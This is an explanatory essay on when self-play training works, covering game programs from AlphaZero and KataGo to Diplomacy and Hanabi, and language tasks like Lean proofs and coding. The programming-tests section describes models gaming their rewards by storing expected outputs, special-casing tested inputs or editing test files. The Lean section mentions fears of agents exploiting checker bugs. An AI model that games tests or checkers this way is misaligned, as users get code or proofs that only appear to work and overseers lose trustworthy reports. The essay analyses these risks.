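- Teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
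- Novelty. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produced in the network, and then from those that grandmasters' games produced. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit, which eliminated another 27.1% of what remained.

Passing the novelty filter is only suggestive evidence that a concept was new to humans. The concepts came from AlphaZero's play, so we could expect them to fit its games better than human games. A grandmaster might also know an idea that rarely comes up in actual games.

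Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a test without being told what the concepts were. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

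Overall, their success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with that mix of results the ordinary standard error would be at least 0.3, which makes the evidence for learning considerably weaker.

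The test also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero included this comparison, and that version learned much less from random positions. The grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

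In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the experts. This example looks more like a new use of known ideas than an idea people lacked altogether.

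### Professional Go after AlphaGo

If the programs found useful ideas that people could understand, human play should have improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, 5.8 million moves in all. For each move, they estimated how much KataGo's choice would have raised the player's chance of winning. By this measure, the quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

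Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first differed from all earlier recorded games. Before 2016, these new moves lowered players' winning chances by 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

Memorising a program's moves can't explain all of this improvement. Quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left the recorded sequences. However, the study used KataGo to rate the moves, so it would not detect any mistakes that players learned from programs with the same weaknesses.

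Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. The evidence that access to the programs mattered is stronger. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source program like AlphaZero, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

The change looks smaller when viewed over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games people played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had transformed opening play. Beheim concludes that play by humans and self-taught systems has largely converged.

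This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of a game. A player can begin in a traditional way and still play something new on move 12. In its corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero likewise played new variations on openings that people already used.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program started from random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

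The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary.

The new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounded and captured the group. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimates is enough to play much better than the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

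The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Human experts also learned the adversary's method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. One of them was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team.

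In self-play, KataGo's opponent had little reason to aim for such rings, so KataGo's network had little experience of them. Search didn't fix this, probably because the network misjudges many of these positions in the same way, and averaging its evaluations can't cancel a shared error. KataGo isn't the only system with this problem. The paper cites a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero, which won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move.

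In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a KataGo network that had already been trained on hand-picked examples of the attack, a network they trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network that used a transformer instead of a convolutional design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks were further variations on the ring.

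A superhuman rating describes a program's average results against the opponents it has met, and doesn't guarantee good play in every position the rules allow. KataGo, for example, lacked at least one piece of knowledge that people had, since even an amateur can see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger.

### Outplaying weak players without self-play

Even without self-play, a program can surpass the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in Lichess chess games, using only games between players below a set rating. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

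A model trained on human games learns how often players choose each move in a given position. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. If the model picks moves in the same proportions, it finds the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. If it always picks the most common move, it finds the best one every time. A temperature of 0.5 gives a result between these two by squaring each move's share and rescaling the results to total 100%, which raises the best move's probability to about 73%. Zhang and colleagues' models played best at low temperatures.

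This works only when players make different mistakes. If 40% find the best move but 45% make the same mistake, the model will always make that mistake and do worse than the average player. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

The Lichess model can't improve as far as a self-play system because it can only choose among the moves favoured by the players it learned from. If hardly anyone plays the best move, the model won't find it by choosing the most common one. AlphaGo Zero's search could raise the probability of a rare move when it led to better positions, and the next round of training built on that improvement. Training the Lichess model again on its own most common moves would not bring a comparable improvement, because those moves would no longer contain the differences between players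 that allowed their mistakes to cancel out.

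## Which properties of a game make self-play work?

AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself and then beat opponents it had never played. In some other games, systems trained the same way do badly with unfamiliar players. The difference depends largely on whether the game has exactly two players and is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Why practice against a copy can be enough

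A minimax strategy guarantees the best worst-case result. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing at random, with each move equally likely. Nobody can beat that on average, even if they know the strategy. But because it limits losses rather than maximising wins, it also only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

Suppose self-play ends with strategy x for the first player and y for the second, and neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. A stranger who trained separately might have reached a different equilibrium, x′ and y′. If u is the first player's average result, then

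u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first and third steps hold because the first player can't gain by switching strategy in either equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because the second player can't gain by switching either, and in a zero-sum game the second player gains only by lowering u. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four results are equal. Strategy x therefore does as well against the stranger's y′ as against y. It does at least as well against any other strategy, because y is a best reply to x.

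Sokota and colleagues tested this with Ataraxos, the Stratego program. They spread its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer over three weeks, told him that the program would not adapt, and paid him $100 for each win. Niemeijer had time to look for a weakness but won only once. However, programs only approximate an equilibrium, which is why KataGo can lose to an amateur who knows its weakness.

### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

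Self-play may also never settle on an equilibrium. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns the best reply to the previous version, the versions play rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the player makes no progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the latest one will also beat all the earlier ones, which is false in rock-paper-scissors.

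One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. If the first version plays rock, and later versions switch moves whenever two replies are equally good, the first ten play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. That makes four rocks, three papers and three scissors, close to a third each. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to an equilibrium.

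According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. Ataraxos damped these cycles by restraining how its policy changed, starting with strong restraint and large updates, then reducing both together.

Even Go contains enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a family of strategies that use their opening moves to exchange identification numbers. Each player first fills one half of the board in an order that encodes its number, and there are more than 2^1000 possible orders. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared list of winners, and the listed loser resigns.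 The list can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle of 2^1000 strategies.

Nobody plays Go like that, and any decent player would beat these strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It widens in the middle and narrows again near perfect play.

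To test this, they sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying the depth and random seeds of standard search programs. They then simulated training with a group of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies, while groups above a certain size almost always reached the strongest ones. The samples had the predicted shape, but this is limited evidence. Varying the search depth builds a range of skill levels into the sample, and the Go board was only 3 by 3.

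If the account is right, it helps explain why AlphaZero could succeed with plain self-play. Search makes even a poorly trained player fairly strong, so training starts at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in. Imitating people also raises the starting level.

### StarCraft: human games and a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a partly hidden map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players, and further training raised it above 99.8%.

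That further training took place in a league with three types of player. Main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, playing more often against those they tended to lose to. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters for weaknesses in the whole league. Twelve players trained for 44 days, each using 32 TPUs.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured what the human data contributed, using shorter runs on one map with one of the game's three races.

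| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent (rated 418). Starting from a program trained to imitate human players improved little on imitation alone, but keeping AlphaStar close to human play throughout training helped much more. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. A player that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random experiments will almost never produce the thousands of actions needed to build them and use them well.

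The choice of opponents mattered less in these tests. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the mixture of current and past opponents, but led to more forgetting. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both types of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824.

The short runs don't prove that StarCraft can't be learned from scratch. Straka and colleagues' program surpassed human players at Generals.io using plain self-play without a league, although Generals.io is a much simpler game.

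### Diplomacy: two players and seven

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe before 1914. Each player commands several units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, and a support order works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA without human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA looked for new ones by changing a few neighbouring orders in combinations that already worked. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Programs trained to exploit DORA still beat it in 86% to 90% of games, so its strategy was far from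 minimax.

In the full game, seven players compete for the same points, so an equal share is 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in games with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. They trained a third program with a method similar to DORA's, but it began by learning from human games and considered only moves suggested by a network trained on those games.

| One player | Six copies of | Score of the one player |
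|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA playing with six SearchBots did slightly worse than average, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs did very badly. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly with each other, although they had the same rules, method and reward. The seven-player tests included no human players, so SearchBot stands in for human play.

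The points in Diplomacy add up to a fixed total, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. Suppose two allies want to attack a province, and the attack succeeds only if one moves in and the other supports the move. Either can take either role, so there are two good plans:

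| | Second ally supports | Second ally attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First ally attacks | Both gain 1 | Both gain 0 |
| First ally supports | Both gain 0 | Both gain 1 |

Both plans are equilibria, since neither ally gains by changing roles alone. But an ally who learned one plan gets nothing with a partner who learned the other. The chain of inequalities no longer holds, because a gain for one ally is not a loss for the other. The rules reward both plans equally, so a program can't learn from them which one people use.

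Games with more than two players don't always have this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play was enough for superhuman six-player poker, where players don't need to form alliances. For Diplomacy, human games can supply the missing information. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises departures from human play. The method predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation did and played much better.

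### Hanabi: private meanings for hints

Hanabi has no opponents. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards of each colour in ascending order. They can give a limited number of hints, each revealing which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The highest possible score is 25.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the difficulty with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers score 1 point and the other scores 0.9. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine better levers. Partners who trained separately rarely settle on the same one, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it's the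 only one that stands out.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains a program with a copy of itself that sees Hanabi's colours randomly swapped. A private code such as "red means discard your first card" then stops working, because the partner sees a different colour. They trained 12 programs with each method and paired them up.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
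|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when programs play with their own partners. In one mismatched pair from self-play, one program used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card".

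Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with a self-play program, averaging 9.15 points, and one with an other-play program, averaging 15.75. But other-play can't remove every private code. A program can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", since swapping the colours doesn't affect that. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that other-play can leave several incompatible solutions with no consistent way to choose between them.

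More recent programs still lack some human conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared how often played cards failed with how often they should have failed if players had used only the literal content of hints. The gap was 26 percentage points for people on an online platform whose community teaches its own system of conventions, and 22 points for the most advanced of five levels of programs trained without human games.

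Most of the difference came from rare situations in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another. After such colour hints, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the program. The program still scored higher on average (24.16 against 18.52), so its weakness was not a lack of general skill. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) measures how well programs play with people by using stand-ins for human partners, and building these stand-ins required records of human games.

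### Negotiation: drifting away from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each player. A computer could score any deal by adding up the values of the items each player received, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree.

The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people and then practised with each other. When both programs kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues report this divergence without measuring it. To counter it, they kept one program fixed and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of practice.

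With these safeguards, practice raised the program's average score against the frozen imitator from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. But against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 77% to 67%. The program had learned to repeat its demands. The imitator tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before sending each message outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but reached a deal only 57% of the time.

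The drift from English follows from how the game awards points. If both programs start saying "hat" for a ball and "ball" for a hat, they can still reach the same deals and earn the same points, so nothing in the reward pushes them back to the usual meanings. Word meanings are conventions, like the choice of lever or the meaning of a hint in Hanabi, and they work because other people use them too. A program can't work them out from any rulebook for the negotiation game and can learn them only from people or from records of what people have said.

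Once a program has learned these meanings, self-play can still improve how it uses them. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had language models play a version of the same negotiation game with cooperative, competitive and mixed goals. Self-play multiplied their scores with each other by 14 to 17 and their scores with people by 2.5 to 6. These factors are large partly because the models did so badly at first. The models had also already learned English from human text, much as the successful Diplomacy program started from human games.

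### Six conditions

Two of the conditions in the table below are practical. An automatic final score and games that are easy to repeat let a program learn from millions of games, whereas Hu and colleagues' volunteers played 40 games in all. An exact simulator ensures that tactics that work in training also work in the real game. Lewis and colleagues could simulate the rules exactly but not the people, so their program learned a tactic that worked only on the model imitating people.

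Game results are more informative when the players are evenly matched. If one side wins 99% of the time, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit between equals. A copy of the program is always about as strong as the program itself, and *Learning to Play* describes this as a natural curriculum from easy to hard.

The first four properties in the table concern training with copies of the system, and the last two determine whether the resulting skill carries over to play with people.

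| Condition | Chess, shogi and Go | StarCraft II | Diplomacy, two players | Diplomacy, seven players | Hanabi | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator of the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic final score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matched opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Matched partner | Yes |
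| Two-player zero-sum structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No dependence on human conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

These conditions don't guarantee that self-play will succeed. StarCraft meets nearly all of them, yet AlphaStar learned very little without human data. A program also has to come across good moves often enough to learn from them, which is much harder in StarCraft than in Go.

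## Do language tasks have environments defined by rules?

Every language task has exact rules at the level of single words. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a fixed list, and each new position is the old text with the chosen token added. A program can simulate this perfectly with little computation. But these rules don't determine whether the finished text is correct or useful, so they provide no equivalent of a win or loss.

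The table compares six kinds of task with a board game, using the conditions that helped self-play there.

| Task | Legal moves | Final score | Opponent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof steps that a checker accepts | Exact: the proof is complete or it isn't | None | A supply of worthwhile theorems, and a check on what they mean |
| Programming | Code that the computer can run | Tests passed | None, unless someone keeps writing harder tests | A check on untested behaviour |
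| Text versions of games | The game's moves, written as text | The game's result | A copy of the model | Little, if the game has two players and is zero-sum |
| Factual questions | Any answer | Agreement with a recorded answer | None | A score for questions that nobody has answered |
| Legal argument | Any argument that the court's procedure allows | The court's decision | The other side's lawyer | A judge who is quick, cheap and consistent |
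| Essays and advice | Any text | Readers' opinions, or what happens later | None | An agreed standard, or quick results |

### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, as Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A complete theorem with its proof can be very short:

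```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor; exact h.2; exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem. The letters p and q stand for any two claims, ∧ means "and", and h is the assumption that p and q are both true. The theorem is that q and p are then both true. The second line proves it in three steps called tactics. Lean keeps a list of the goals that still need a proof and updates it after each tactic.

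| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | q ∧ p |
| constructor | Splits the goal into its two halves | q, p |
| exact h.2 | Proves q with the second half of h | p |
| exact h.1 | Proves p with the first half of h | none |

If the second tactic were "exact h.1", Lean would reject it, because h.1 proves p and the current goal is q. The tactics also build a full record of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. A faulty tactic therefore can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is faulty too.

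Proving a theorem in Lean looks a lot like playing a board game, and *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) treats it as one. The open goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and Lean computes the next position. The program chooses tactics with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's. It needs only one good tactic for each goal, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves, just as the proof that checkers is a draw had to cover every reply by the opponent.

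Unlike an opponent's replies, though, the leftover goals don't get harder as the program improves. The program learns little from another attempt at a theorem it always proves or never proves. In place of a matched opponent, Kripner and Straka use a "matchmaker" that gives less weight to theorems the program has proved several times in a row or has never proved. This requires many theorems of varying difficulty, which they took from a collection of existing mathematics that software had translated into Lean.

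Good moves are also harder to find in theorem proving than in Go. A Go player never has more than 362 moves to choose from, but a tactic can contain formulas of any length, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. Kripner and Straka write that producing valid and varied tactics is itself a challenge. They trained their network on mathematical text, Lean code and human proofs before it began to learn from its own proofs. AlphaStar similarly needed human games to get started in StarCraft.

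### What Lean doesn't check

Lean accepts proofs of 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and so on without end. A program rewarded for every new theorem could collect rewards forever this way, because the rules of proof don't make one true statement more interesting than another. People face a version of this problem too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) would welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that the effort would be a waste of resources at best if it were done poorly.

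Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

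That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is worse, because Lean would accept the proof and a program in training would be rewarded for proving a different theorem from the one intended.

Gaps between a paper and its code are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with such code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

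Comparing the two can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

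People can also write misleading definitions on purpose. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Some of the tricks add a false assumption, which a standard command reveals. Three others change a definition or a type and pass every automated check, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice them.

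The checking software can also have bugs. Kripner and Straka found that an interface they used to run Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and checked it again separately. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent attempt this without being told to. Breitner responded by writing a new checker, con-leche, and supplying a formal proof that it works correctly.

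### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

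Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but a day was enough to certify the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe what they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
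- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, including con-leche, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. Those proofs rely on ordinary set theory.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

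Lean can't pick a problem or write its formal statement. People had picked this one in the 19th century and had written the formal statement before the proof existed. Given both, an exact checker can settle a question at the forefront of a field, even when the proof is far too long for anyone to follow.

Lean's verdict also doesn't depend on a proof's length or clarity. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of the proof would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary. Mathematicians could learn more from a much shorter proof, but Lean would give it the same verdict.

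Crediting the proof to self-play would be a guess without a published account of Claude's training, because the certification covers only the proof. The result does resemble a hypothetical example from Schaul (2024). *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* describes a program inside a closed system that proposes lemmas, proves them with Lean's help, and builds on them until it reaches the Riemann hypothesis. The real case was less closed. Claude is a language model, and such models start from human text. The proof also builds on Mathlib, which people wrote, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

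An exact checker may soon cover much more mathematics than people have already formalised. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. Ordinary proofs in English can therefore be checked exactly too, provided that someone checks the translation into Lean.

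### Why software tests are weaker

The rules for writing a program are as clear as those for writing a proof, since the computer either runs the code or reports an error. The finished program is usually judged by tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, tests check only those inputs.

Suppose a program that checks for leap years returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by four. It would pass 199 tests in a row, one for each year from 1901 to 2099. But it's wrong about 1900 and 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

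Testing everything is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take 585 years to try them all. Random samples help only with common errors. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, a thousand random tests miss it 37% of the time.

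This formula also assumes that the program was written without regard to the tests, which is false when a model is trained with a reward for passing them. The model will learn whatever passes the tests, which may include storing the expected outputs, treating the tested inputs as special cases, or changing the test files if it has access to them. This differs from Go, where the rules determine who won however odd the moves look, because a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

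Programmers can get a stronger guarantee by proving, in Lean or a similar language, that a program meets a formal specification for every input. Someone still has to write the specification, and it can be wrong in the same way as the misstated version of Fermat's theorem. This risk is small for a sorting function, because a few lines define what "sorted" means. Nobody has a complete specification for a web shop or a text editor.

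### Games in text, facts, law and advice

Text versions of board games are the easiest case. The model writes its move as text, a game program rejects illegal moves and reports the winner, and a copy of the model plays the other side. A two-player, zero-sum game set up this way meets the same conditions as chess. Games that involve talking to people also depend on conventions about what words mean. Lewis and colleagues' negotiating programs began to lose these conventions when they practised only with each other.

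Factual questions are easy to score if someone has recorded the right answers, but no set of rules determines the population of a town the way the rules of chess determine which moves are good. A model that generates and answers its own questions is only computing from what it already has, so the data processing inequality implies that it can't gain information about the town. It can still draw conclusions by combining facts it learned separately, and practice might make it better at that. It needs an outside source, such as a search engine or a measurement, to learn new facts.

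Legal argument resembles a game more than the other everyday tasks do. Two sides have opposed interests, a procedure limits what each may do, and a judge announces the result. But the written law often doesn't determine who should win a contested case, and real judges are far too slow to decide the millions of cases self-play would need. A simulated judge would be fast, but two models arguing before it would learn what persuades the simulation. Lewis and colleagues saw a similar problem in negotiation, where repeating a demand worked on a program that imitated people but not on real people.

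Essays and advice have no set procedure for judging their quality. Two good editors may disagree about an essay, and it may take years to learn whether advice on a career or an illness was good.

### Closed systems and learned judges

Schaul asks how far a system can improve without outside input. An agent learns inside the closed system while an outside observer measures its performance but sends nothing back. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function. For this to work, the feedback must stay aligned with what the observer wants, and the agent's experience must cover everything the observer cares about. The agent also needs enough computation, though Schaul expects this to become less of an obstacle over time.

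Go fully meets the condition on feedback, because the program and the observer use the same rule to decide who has won. Coverage is harder to achieve, even in Go. KataGo had an exact win signal throughout its training, but its training games rarely included the large rings of stones that amateurs later used to beat it.

In language, feedback is the main difficulty. Schaul thought that no method then in use for training language models gave feedback good enough for a closed system. Predicting the next word can't take a model beyond its training text. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to predict those preferences can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

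Schaul proposes training on many "language games", where a language game is any interaction that code can run and that ends with a score for each player. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for good language in general. The system could also play a game for a while and drop it if it did more harm than good, which should be easier than predicting the harm in advance.

Schaul concedes that this proposal is almost a tautology, since any interactive way of generating data with usable feedback counts as a language game. Calling a trial a language game doesn't provide a judge for it. Selecting the games also takes judgement, and Schaul calls it "an open research question" whether a closed system can select them using substitutes such as the speed of learning.

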